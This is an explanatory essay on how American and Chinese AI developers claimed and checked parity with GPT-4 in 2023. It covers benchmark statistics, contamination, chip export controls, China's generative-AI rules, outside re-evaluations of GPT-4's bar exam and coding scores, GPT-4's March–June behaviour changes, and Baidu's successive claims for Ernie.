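# How Chinese and American AI developers claimed and checked capability in 2023

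## The 2023 contest and the kinds of evidence behind a capability claim

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developer trains it by running a very large body of writing through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and adjusting them to improve the predictions. After enough training, the model can answer questions, translate, write computer code and hold a conversation. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released a chatbot built on such a model, ChatGPT, on the web at the end of November 2022. Over the next year, companies in the United States and China hurried to match it, and several said publicly that they had.

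A parity claim is a public statement that one developer's model equals or beats a named rival's. In 2023 the rival was usually an OpenAI model, and from March onwards it was usually GPT-4, the year's leading frontier model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given date. The weight a parity claim deserves depends on who could test it and how.

### Models and tests

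Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's app or interface, if at all. GPT-4 was closed, and OpenAI also kept its size and training methods secret. Many developers of closed models sell access through an API, a programming interface that lets a customer's software send questions to the developer's computers and get answers back, thousands at a time if needed. Other developers release open-weights models, publishing the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and inspect the model without asking the developer.

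Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and they often post the results on a public ranking called a leaderboard. A model usually scores higher with few-shot prompting, in which the tester shows it a few solved examples before the real question (five-shot means five). It is therefore unfair to compare one model's five-shot result with another model's result without examples.

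Chance also affects scores. A model that gets 80% of questions right in the long run will typically score about four points above or below that on a 100-question test (the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04). A three-point lead on a test this short is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can also inflate a score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 1,000-question benchmark without having seen the questions, but 200 of them were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It gets those 200 right, plus 480 of the other 800, and scores 68%. The extra eight points come from memorisation, which a reader can't detect from the score alone.

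### The developers and the year

The main American developers were OpenAI, backed by Microsoft; Google; Anthropic, a start-up that makes the Claude models; and Meta, the owner of Facebook, which released the weights of its Llama models. China had more. Baidu runs the country's largest search engine, Alibaba its best-known online shops, Tencent the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance the video apps Douyin and TikTok. Huawei, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the image-recognition company SenseTime also built models. The start-ups included Baichuan, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu AI, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*. DeepSeek joined them in the summer of 2023 with money from a hedge fund, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. By September,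 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, counted more than 70 Chinese language models with over a billion weights each, according to The Decoder's *Baidu claims to rival OpenAI's GPT-4 with Ernie 4.0 chatbot*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Meta releases the first Llama models to researchers |
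| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, Anthropic releases Claude, and Baidu presents Ernie Bot |
| April 2023 | Alibaba and SenseTime announce their chatbots |
| May 2023 | iFlytek presents its Spark model |
| July 2023 | Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2; China issues its rules on generative AI |
| 31 August 2023 | Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu open their chatbots to the Chinese public |
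| 17 October 2023 | Baidu presents Ernie 4.0; the United States tightens its chip controls |
| November 2023 | 01.AI publishes the weights of Yi-34B; DeepSeek releases its first model |
| 6 December 2023 | Google announces Gemini |

Baidu had been working on Ernie since 2019, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms seek homegrown versions* (2023). In the same report, Will Duan, a Shenzhen founder whose company had been using an earlier Baidu chatbot, judged ChatGPT at least a generation more powerful than anything then available in China, though weaker at some things, such as following the context of a conversation. This is one customer's opinion, but it gives some idea of the gap Chinese developers had to close a few months before they began announcing parity.

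### The chip controls

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of ChatGPT and the US Commerce Department's chip export controls a month earlier as "dual shocks" that hit China's AI developers in late 2022. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and the best of these come from the American company Nvidia. In late August 2022 the department sent Nvidia and its competitor AMD notices limiting what they could ship to China, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini recounts, and on 7 October it turned the limits into a general rule.

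The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes a rule that, from 21 October 2022, required exporters to have a licence to send advanced computing chips to China, or to send items there for use in a supercomputer. The rule also covered the machinery and American staff that Chinese factories would need to make such chips themselves. The Commerce Department gave military reasons for the rule, citing weapons design, faster military decisions and surveillance.

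The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips above a set rate, the "interconnect bandwidth". Nvidia therefore made versions of its chips with slower links, the A800 and H800, and sold them legally to Chinese customers. The department closed this gap on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that the new rule drops interconnect bandwidth as a test and covers any chip that exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. The rule also extends the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which might otherwise have bought the chips abroad.

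The new chip rule took effect on 16 November 2023, so most of the Chinese models in the timeline date from when the looser rule applied and their developers could still buy slowed-down Nvidia chips. The controls made parity harder to reach and perhaps more tempting to announce, but they are not evidence of how good any particular model was.

### Who could use whose model

OpenAI did not let people in mainland China or Hong Kong open accounts. The company told Reuters in February 2023 that conditions in some countries made it "difficult or impossible" to offer the service in keeping with its mission. Gordon (2023) wrote about ChatGPT for Fortune from Hong Kong in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'* and had to admit never having tried it.

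Reuters found that the Chinese authorities had not blocked ChatGPT in early 2023, although some later coverage, including DW's *China* (2023), describes it as banned. The authorities were discouraging it, however. Regulators told Tencent and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by ThePrint.

In practice, curious users got around the barrier with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Companies used proxies or went through Microsoft. Many Chinese start-ups could reach OpenAI's API until mid-2024, when OpenAI warned them that it would begin blocking such traffic on 9 July, according to a Chinese state-owned newspaper cited by Reuters. In 2023, a Chinese laboratory could therefore usually find a way to compare its own model with OpenAI's, but an ordinary Chinese reader had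 a much harder time checking a claim of parity.

Foreigners faced a different obstacle with Chinese models because for much of the year there was no public product to test. On 10 July 2023 seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. Article 17, in the translation that AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces, requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which covers more or less any popular chatbot. The Library of Congress's *China* (2023) says the rules also count a programming interface as a service, so a developer could not avoid them by offering the public an API instead of an app. Reuters, in a report that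 Dawn carried, noted that other countries did not require clearance before a mass-market release.

Article 2 exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. A developer could therefore build a model, test it in private and announce the results without approval, before anyone else could try it. Ernie's trial lasted more than five months and was open only to selected users. In mid-2023 people could download its app, but the South China Morning Post found that they needed a further permit to use any of its functions.

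The first approvals came at the end of August. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) named Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu, MiniMax and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the recipients. TechNode (2023) put the first group at eight and reported that Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek were preparing to follow. The assessment concerned security and content, so approval did not certify a model's quality. Article 19 requires developers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask, but it also requires the inspectors to keep trade secrets. The regulators did not tell the public anything they learned about a model's abilities.

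Even after the launch, reports differed on how easily foreigners could use Ernie. The trade site Voicebot reported in *Baidu Releases Generative AI Chatbot Ernie Bot to General Public in China* (2023) that the mobile app required a Chinese phone number. A few days later, Zhang (2023) wrote in *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure* that anyone in the world could now play with it. Both may be right if Baidu's website was less strict than its app. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao accepted an Apple ID instead of a phone number, according to KrASIA. Phone number requirements made access harder for foreign testers and sometimes blocked it completely, but they did not apply everywhere.

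### Five grades of evidence

Because access varied so much, so did the evidence behind the claims of 2023. It falls into five grades, based mainly on how much control the developer keeps over the result. From weakest to strongest, they are the staged demonstration (grade 1), the test cited in a press release (grade 2), the leaderboard entry (grade 3), the outside test through an API (grade 4) and the outside test on downloaded weights (grade 5). The grades rate the evidence, not the model, so a company that shows only a video may still be telling the truth.

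Baidu's presentation of Ernie in March 2023 is a clear example of grade 1. On stage, Li showed the audience pre-recorded sessions with the chatbot. If the footage is honest, such a demonstration shows that the model produced those answers at least once. Viewers cannot tell how many attempts the company discarded, or how the model would handle a question from the audience. A live demonstration, such as the one Fortune (2023) describes at Baidu's October event, is somewhat better evidence because mistakes would be visible, but the presenter still picks the tasks. Whether live or recorded, a demonstration of one model does not measure its rival's performance.

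Claims at grade 2 include a number. In June 2023 Baidu said that a newer Ernie had surpassed ChatGPT in general abilities and GPT-4 in several Chinese-language ones, citing a test by a state newspaper, China Science Daily. Such a claim is better evidence than a video because it can turn out to be wrong. But the company chooses which tests to mention, and nobody can repeat the comparison unless it publishes the questions, the prompts and the exact versions of both models. The scores that American companies published for their own closed models also belong at this grade. OpenAI and Google documented their tests at greater length than Baidu did, which makes their numbers easier to criticise, but those numbers are still not independent.

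A leaderboard (grade 3) tests every model on the same questions with the same scoring rule, and its organiser may publish results that a company would rather not see. In December 2023 Reuters' *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie Bot has more than 100 mln users* (2023) cited a ranking in which Ernie led all the Chinese chatbots with 79.02 points but scored more than ten points below the newest version of ChatGPT. Leaderboards also have weaknesses. Some organisers let developers run the test themselves and send in the score. If the questions are public, they can leak into training data, by accident or otherwise. There are also many leaderboards, so a company can advertise the ones it wins. According to the profile in KrASIA, Ernie 3.5 had come top in more than ten "authoritative international evaluations" by August.

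The great advantage of API access, at grade 4, is that outsiders choose the questions. A tester can write new questions that were not in any model's training data, put the same ones to both rivals and ask each question many times. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, calls this access "black-box" because the tester sees only the outputs, and treats it as the minimum an auditor should have. It also describes the results of such tests as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong for a commercial model, because the developer can replace the model behind the API from one week to the next and the tester may never know.

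The interface may also contain more than the model. The news agency AFP tried Ernie on its release and reported that the chatbot gave state-approved answers to questions on taboo subjects and sometimes would not process them at all (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). A tester who marks those refusals as wrong answers is measuring censorship along with ability. American chatbots also refuse some requests, so the same caution applies to them. Typing questions into a consumer app, as AFP did, is also a weaker test than using an API, because the tester asks few questions and cannot control the settings.

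Downloaded weights (grade 5) remove most of these problems. The tester has a fixed copy that the developer cannot alter, and can run it in any country without showing the developer the questions. Running the model directly also avoids any filters in the app. ChinaFile reports that people who ran DeepSeek's later models on their own machines escaped much of the censorship in the official app, though some had been trained into the weights. Having the weights also lets the tester examine more of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that many of the best methods require access to the weights and the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer, as well as the chance to train it further and see what changes.

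But published weights usually come without the training data, so a tester who suspects contamination cannot search the data for benchmark questions. The tester can still look for signs of contamination, such as a drop in the score when the questions are reworded. A tester also cannot use one model's weights to learn anything certain about a stronger model that the same company has not released.

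## OpenAI's claims for GPT-4 and how outsiders tested them

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and developers who claimed parity that year usually compared their models with it. GPT-4's scores need checking as well as theirs. Most of GPT-4's scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which is grade 2 evidence on the scale above. OpenAI picked the tests and, apart from the bar exam, ran them itself, on versions of the model that the public could not yet use.

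### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams written for people and on standard research benchmarks. The most widely repeated result came from a simulated American bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. GPT-4 reportedly scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, scored in the bottom 10%. The full results were more mixed, as this selection shows.

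| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298/400 (about 90th percentile) | 213/400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Verbal, for graduate school | 169/170 (about 99th) | 154/170 (about 63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4/6 (about 54th) | 4/6 (about 54th) |
| AP English Literature, for high schools | 2/5 (8th–22nd) | 2/5 (8th–22nd) |
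| Codeforces programming contests | rating 392 (below 5th) | rating 260 (below 5th) |
| MMLU, multiple choice in 57 subjects | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| GSM-8K, school mathematics | 92.0% | 57.1% |

OpenAI deserves some credit for printing the poor results next to the good ones. It also disclosed that the mathematics comparison was uneven, because GPT-4 had trained on part of GSM-8K's practice questions and the testers prompted it to reason step by step. OpenAI advised readers to treat the 92% score as falling between an ordinary few-shot score and the score of a system tuned for that benchmark. The MMLU figure, a five-shot result, became the score rivals tried to beat, and Google compared Gemini with it in December.

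The report gives much less detail about the model itself. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained on public and licensed data, nearly all from before September 2021, and then trained further on human feedback to shape its behaviour. The company withheld the model's size, the rest of its architecture, the hardware and computing power, the make-up of the training data and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4", and promised to share more with some outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Outsiders could not tell how much each concern contributed to the secrecy.

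An appendix shows that the versions of GPT-4 that took the exams differed slightly from the one customers got. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice papers on a snapshot from 1 March 2023, the written papers on an unfinished one from 23 February, and a biology olympiad paper on one from December 2022. The benchmark scores, including MMLU, came from the base model, which is GPT-4 before training on human feedback. OpenAI argued that this hardly mattered, because the base and finished models averaged 73.7% and 74.0% on the multiple-choice exams. Some individual exam scores changed much more, with AP Chemistry rising from 58.3% to 71.7% and SAT Math falling from 91.4% to 86.2%.

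### The bar exam: one score, four percentiles

GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half of the Uniform Bar Exam and 140 out of 200 on the other half, which consists of essays and practical writing tasks. Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, ran the test with colleagues from Casetext, a legal software company that had recently launched an assistant powered by GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). The testers did not work for OpenAI, but the evaluation was not independent because some of them were selling a product built on the model.

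Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find out where the 90th percentile came from. OpenAI's report cites score distributions for other exams but none for the bar exam, and the body that writes it does not publish percentiles. A draft paper by the testers mentioned the figure only in a footnote, crediting a chart from "a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the comparison group was the people who sat the Illinois bar exam in February 2019.

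*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) showed how much GPT-4's percentile depends on which test takers it is compared with. Most American law graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score in the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore higher than those of a much larger share of candidates in February than in July, when it is at the 68th percentile.

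The July exam also includes repeaters, about 23% of candidates nationally, so Martínez next estimated the scores of first-time candidates alone. Their average is 287.6, and the percentiles in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above that average, or about 0.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of first-time candidates scored lower than GPT-4.

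The last step removes everyone who failed, to compare GPT-4 with people qualified to practise. Take 1,000 first-time candidates. About 308 score below 270, the most common pass mark, which leaves 692. About 617 of the original thousand score below 298, and 309 of those passed. GPT-4 therefore beats 309 of the 692, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is what the same sum yields for a round score of 300.)

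| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The lower two rows are estimates based on the assumptions that scores follow a bell curve and that first-time candidates' multiple-choice and essay scores vary as much as all candidates' do. The July figure relies only on the Illinois chart, not on these assumptions, though Illinois was then using an exam similar but not identical to the uniform one.

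Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, since the pandemic may have set law students back. Neither point answers the objection about February. The July chart that Martínez used dates from 2018, so it is also pre-pandemic, and the essay scores affect GPT-4's total, not the strength of the test-takers it is compared with. For a reader who took "top 10%" to mean the top 10% of aspiring lawyers, the 68th percentile is the fairer figure. GPT-3.5 also drops, to about the 1st percentile in July, so the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is still very large.

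Martínez also used the API to check the score. In 50 runs through the official multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, against 75.7% in the original test. Because an outsider had reproduced the published result almost exactly, the multiple-choice half of the score rose from grade 2 to grade 4. However, the result varied with the prompt, from 70.9% when GPT-4 was simply asked to answer the question to 79.5% when it was given worked examples and detailed instructions. Among July candidates, those scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles on that half of the exam.

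The essay marks are less reliable. Official graders follow a detailed guide and practise on the same 30 sample essays until their marks agree. Some of the original testers graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with good answers that Maryland publishes without scores, and at first they knew they were marking GPT-4's work. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks were as high or higher, but those lawyers apparently had no official guide either. An error of nine points would lower GPT-4's essays from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July candidates. GPT-4 would still have passed, because its total of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark. The published version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of about 297 and also concludes that GPT-4 passed.

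### Coding problems from before and after the cutoff

The training cutoff let outsiders check for memorisation without seeing the training data. Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, regularly publishes new problems. If GPT-4 can really solve problems of a given difficulty, it should do about as well on those published after September 2021 as on those published before.

The engineer Horace He tried this with problems from the site's easy category. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but if the date made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would be 1 in 184,756.

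In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the failures on newer problems, since contest problems don't become much harder in a week. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, without access to the internet.

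This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised solutions, but it does not undermine the coding scores in OpenAI's report. As AI Snake Oil acknowledged, OpenAI had used recent contests for its Codeforces test, which is why the rating was so low. GPT-4 could also solve some new problems. Later in 2023, a team from Stanford and Berkeley gave it 50 easy problems from another site, LeetCode, whose first public solutions dated from December 2022, and the March version solved 52% of them. New LeetCode problems can still resemble old ones, so familiarity with similar problems may have contributed to this result.

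Doubt remains about the other exams, because nobody could sort their questions so neatly by date. Readers had to rely on OpenAI's own check. OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each exam question, picked three random strings of 50 characters and searched the training data for them. If any string turned up, the question counted as contaminated. OpenAI then recalculated the score without those questions and reported the lower of the two results. The check flagged 39% of the LSAT, 25% of HumanEval and none of the bar exam. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of research tests, had accidentally got into the training data, and left that benchmark out of its results.

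OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect. Removing the flagged problems lowered GPT-4's HumanEval score from 67.0% to 65.6%. On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 64.1% of the flagged questions correctly and 83.6% of the rest, the opposite of what memorisation should produce. These results are reassuring if the check flagged the right questions, but it may not have. A search for exact strings would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed, as AI Snake Oil pointed out when it called the method "superficial and sloppy". The search also ignored the answers, so it could flag a question when only a widely quoted passage had been in the training data. OpenAI acknowledged in its appendix that the check can err in both directions. Outsiders could have quickly tried a better method with the training data, but OpenAI did not release it.

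### The model that changed between March and June

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) investigated by comparing the March and June snapshots of the model that OpenAI offered through its API. They gave both snapshots identical prompts and turned down the setting that makes answers vary between attempts. The paper first came out in July, and a revised version added more tasks. These are some of the revised results for GPT-4.

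| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime (correct) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle (correct) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Easy programming problems, code run exactly as delivered (passed) | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed (passed) | 52% | 70% |
| Medical licensing questions (correct) | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step questions answered through a software agent (correct) | 1.2% | 37.8% |
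| Opinion survey questions (answered at all) | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The two programming rows show how easily such figures mislead. The testers had asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its programs in the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code. Computers cannot run those marks, so the pass rate fell to 10%. Once the testers removed them, the June version came out ahead by nine problems in fifty, though part of that lead might be luck. The July version of the paper reported only whether the code would run as delivered.

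Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this and to the prime number test in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter, which was later renamed Normal Tech. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do given a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). Developers rarely repeat the long first stage of training that produces most of the capability, but they often adjust behaviour afterwards. A large change in answers is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost an ability.

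The July version of the prime test used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Normal Tech reported a rerun with 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The two critics concluded that neither version was checking for factors, and that the apparent collapse in accuracy was a switch in the default answer from "prime" to "composite".

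Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the March version still scored 84% on the mixed set. Their composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which probably explains why the two results differ. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four-fifths of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and are easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March version could probably recognise an easy composite and called most other numbers prime. The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, which gives a score of roughly 50% on a set that is half prime.

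Part of the change involved the prompt's request for step-by-step reasoning. In March, the average answer was 638 characters long, and the request raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, the average answer was about four characters, just a yes or no, and the request made no difference. Customers who relied on that prompt had lost something useful, even if a different prompt might have restored it. James Zou, a co-author of the paper, told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said more firmly that they had found evidence only of changed behaviour, not of lost capability.

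### What the API could settle

Outsiders used API access to confirm that GPT-4 could pass the multiple-choice half of the bar exam at the level OpenAI claimed. They also found that it reproduced memorised solutions, and measured how its answers changed over three months. This work took a handful of academics and engineers months, without pay, and their corrections reached fewer people than the original numbers did.

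Outsiders could not check some of OpenAI's other claims. Customers had access only to the finished model, so they could test it on MMLU but could not reproduce the 86.4% that OpenAI had measured on the base model. They also could not check the company's statement that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. Nobody outside OpenAI could say what the company had changed between March and June, or why. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, the programmer Willison said the lack of release notes might be the biggest story in the dispute.

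Outsiders' test results also went out of date quickly. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 only because OpenAI still offered both, and it kept each snapshot available for just a few months, according to Normal Tech. When a company announced parity with GPT-4 in the autumn of 2023, the choice of snapshot and prompt could affect the comparison by more than the lead it was claiming. On the prime number test, a rival that scored 60% would have beaten the June version by nine percentage points and lost to the March version by 24.

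## Baidu's claim that Ernie equalled GPT-4

Baidu's claims for its Ernie models quickly became stronger in 2023. In March its chief executive, Robin Li, said Ernie was about two months behind ChatGPT. In June the company said Ernie had passed ChatGPT and beat GPT-4 in some Chinese-language abilities. In October Li said Ernie equalled GPT-4. The evidence did not improve as quickly, and the best outside tests of the October claim came months later.

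### March: "two months behind"

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, showed only recorded sessions, and commentators guessed that the company did not trust Ernie to perform live. According to ChinaFile, Li admitted on stage that the model was "not perfect" and said Baidu was releasing it so soon because "the market demanded it".

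Later that month, Li told the Chinese technology site 36Kr that Ernie was "two months behind" ChatGPT, according to a later article in the South China Morning Post (SCMP). The estimate is hard to check because it depends on how fast both products improve, and on whether Li meant the original ChatGPT or the version that ran on the new GPT-4. It does imply that Ernie would catch up around late May, two months after the interview. Baidu announced on 27 June that it had overtaken ChatGPT.

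### June: ahead in Chinese, behind in English

Baidu said in its June statement that a new model, Ernie 3.5, had surpassed ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) "in comprehensive ability scores" and GPT-4 "in several Chinese capabilities", as Ye (2023) reported for Reuters. The state newspaper China Science Daily had compared the three models on three benchmarks. AGIEval, from Microsoft Research, contains questions from 20 official exams, including the American SAT and China's college entrance exam. C-Eval has almost 14,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. MMLU, which OpenAI had also used to test GPT-4, is in English. IBTimes UK's *Baidu's Ernie Bot makes significant strides, beats ChatGPT on key tests* gives the results by test and language.

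| Test | Ernie 3.5 against ChatGPT | Ernie 3.5 against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AGIEval, exams in Chinese | won | won |
| AGIEval, exams in English | won | lost |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | won | won |
| MMLU (English) | lost | lost |

*Baidu Says Ernie 3.5 Outdid ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Key Metrics* (Ogundare) gives some of the scores. On C-Eval, Ernie scored 71.93, GPT-4 68.57 and ChatGPT 51.70. Another set of scores, 64.37 for Ernie, 56.96 for GPT-4 and 40.27 for ChatGPT, seems to come from AGIEval, though Ogundare does not specify whether it covers the exams in both languages. The article lists MMLU among the benchmarks but gives no scores for it.

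The MMLU scores probably determine which model won overall. Ernie led GPT-4 by 7.4 points on AGIEval and 3.4 on C-Eval, or 10.8 in total. If it trailed by more than 10.8 points on MMLU, GPT-4 would have the higher simple average across the three tests. OpenAI had measured a gap of 16.4 points on MMLU between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Ernie scored below both, so GPT-4 won overall unless the newspaper's results differed a lot from OpenAI's. Ernie's leads of 24.1 and 20.2 points over ChatGPT were too large for any plausible defeat on MMLU to cancel, so "comprehensive ability" fairly described that comparison.

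Baidu's statement was therefore accurate but selective. The company compared Ernie with GPT-4 only in Chinese, where Ernie had won, and its overall comparison with ChatGPT hid Ernie's defeat on MMLU. Some outlets then simplified the claim further. SCMP's headline, which begins *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5*, specifies that Ernie beat GPT-4 "in Chinese language". Ogundare's headline has only "key metrics", so someone who read only the headline would have thought that Ernie had beaten GPT-4 outright.

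The fairness of the test is also hard to judge. The newspaper used few-shot prompts, according to Ogundare, but neither Ogundare nor SCMP gives the prompts, identifies the snapshots of OpenAI's models or names the people who operated Ernie. Contamination is a bigger concern than chance, because developers could download the questions. If the newspaper used all 13,948 C-Eval questions, the standard error of the gap between the two models is only about half a point, far less than Ernie's lead.

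Ernie may also have been able to look up answers. The Decoder's *Baidus unveils Ernie Bot 3.5, which it claims is 50 percent better* describes a new feature that split a query into parts, searched for them in Baidu's own store of facts and in outside search engines, and added the results to the prompt. If the newspaper left this feature on, Ernie could retrieve answers that GPT-4 had to produce from its weights alone. The "50 percent" in the headline came from Li, who told a conference the day before Baidu's statement that "model performance" had risen by more than half since March. Without a stated measure, the figure means very little, since it could describe a benchmark score that rose from 40 to 60 or something quite different.

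Baidu publicised another 2023 test, in which Tsinghua University's journalism school compared seven models on 20 measures. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Tsinghua University Report Ranks Baidu Wenxin Yiyan First Among Chinese Large Language* (Wenxin Yiyan is Ernie Bot's Chinese name), Ernie came first in understanding Chinese, with 92%, and tied with GPT-4 on safety. It came second to GPT-4 in writing quality.

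### October: the claim of equality

Li unveiled Ernie 4.0 on 17 October 2023 in a converted steel mill in Beijing, and this time put questions to the model live. He asked it about buying property, gave it maths problems and requested a novel set in the world of ancient martial arts, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). Engadget's *Baidu's CEO says its ERNIE AI 'is not inferior in any aspect'* (2023) reports that Ernie also solved geometry problems and made a car advertisement in a few minutes from a short text prompt. Che's *Baidu says AI chatbot Ernie now matches OpenAI's GPT-4* (2023) mentions pictures and basic arithmetic.

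None of these reports gives a test score comparing Ernie with GPT-4 or describes GPT-4 attempting the same tasks. The October claim was stronger than the June one but had less published evidence behind it. Fortune's story, which came from Bloomberg, said only that AI models are hard to grade because they are so complex.

Reporters also reported Li's words differently. Ernie is "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4" in Fortune and "not inferior in any aspect" in Engadget, while Che has the milder claim that its "generalised abilities are by no means inferior". In *百度文心4.0 vs OpenAI GPT-4*, the blogger howie.serious quotes the Chinese sentence as 综合水平与GPT-4相比已经毫不逊色, or roughly "its overall level is now in no way inferior to GPT-4's", which is closer to Che's version. The word 毫不 means "not in the least", and an interpreter working at speed could easily turn it into "not in any aspect". Li may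 have meant that the two models were equal overall, not that Ernie matched GPT-4 at every task.

Few people could check Baidu's claim on the day it was made. Access seems to have been by invitation at first, and paying subscribers had to wait until November, according to CNN's *We asked GPT 4 and Chinese rival ERNIE the same questions*. Tencent News, owned by a Baidu competitor, was able to try the model. The blogger Howie.serious then put the same questions to GPT-4 and set the answers side by side. Where Tencent News had left out Ernie 4.0's answer, the blogger used one from Ernie 3.5, presumably for lack of access to the new model.

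Several of the questions were puzzles about the Chinese language. In one, a cyclist whose wheel has slipped says "一把把把把住了", meaning that the cyclist grabbed the handlebar just in time. The four consecutive 把 characters are, in order, part of an expression meaning "in one grab", a marker of the sentence's object, the word for "handlebar", and part of the verb "to hold on". Howie.serious thought Ernie's explanation was too loose to rule out a lucky guess. On a tongue-twister built around 行, which can mean both "capable" and "line of work", Ernie got the meaning right, while GPT-4's more detailed explanation contained two mistakes. Eight tasks chosen by a news site cannot establish parity, but these results gave no sign that Ernie was far behind in Chinese.

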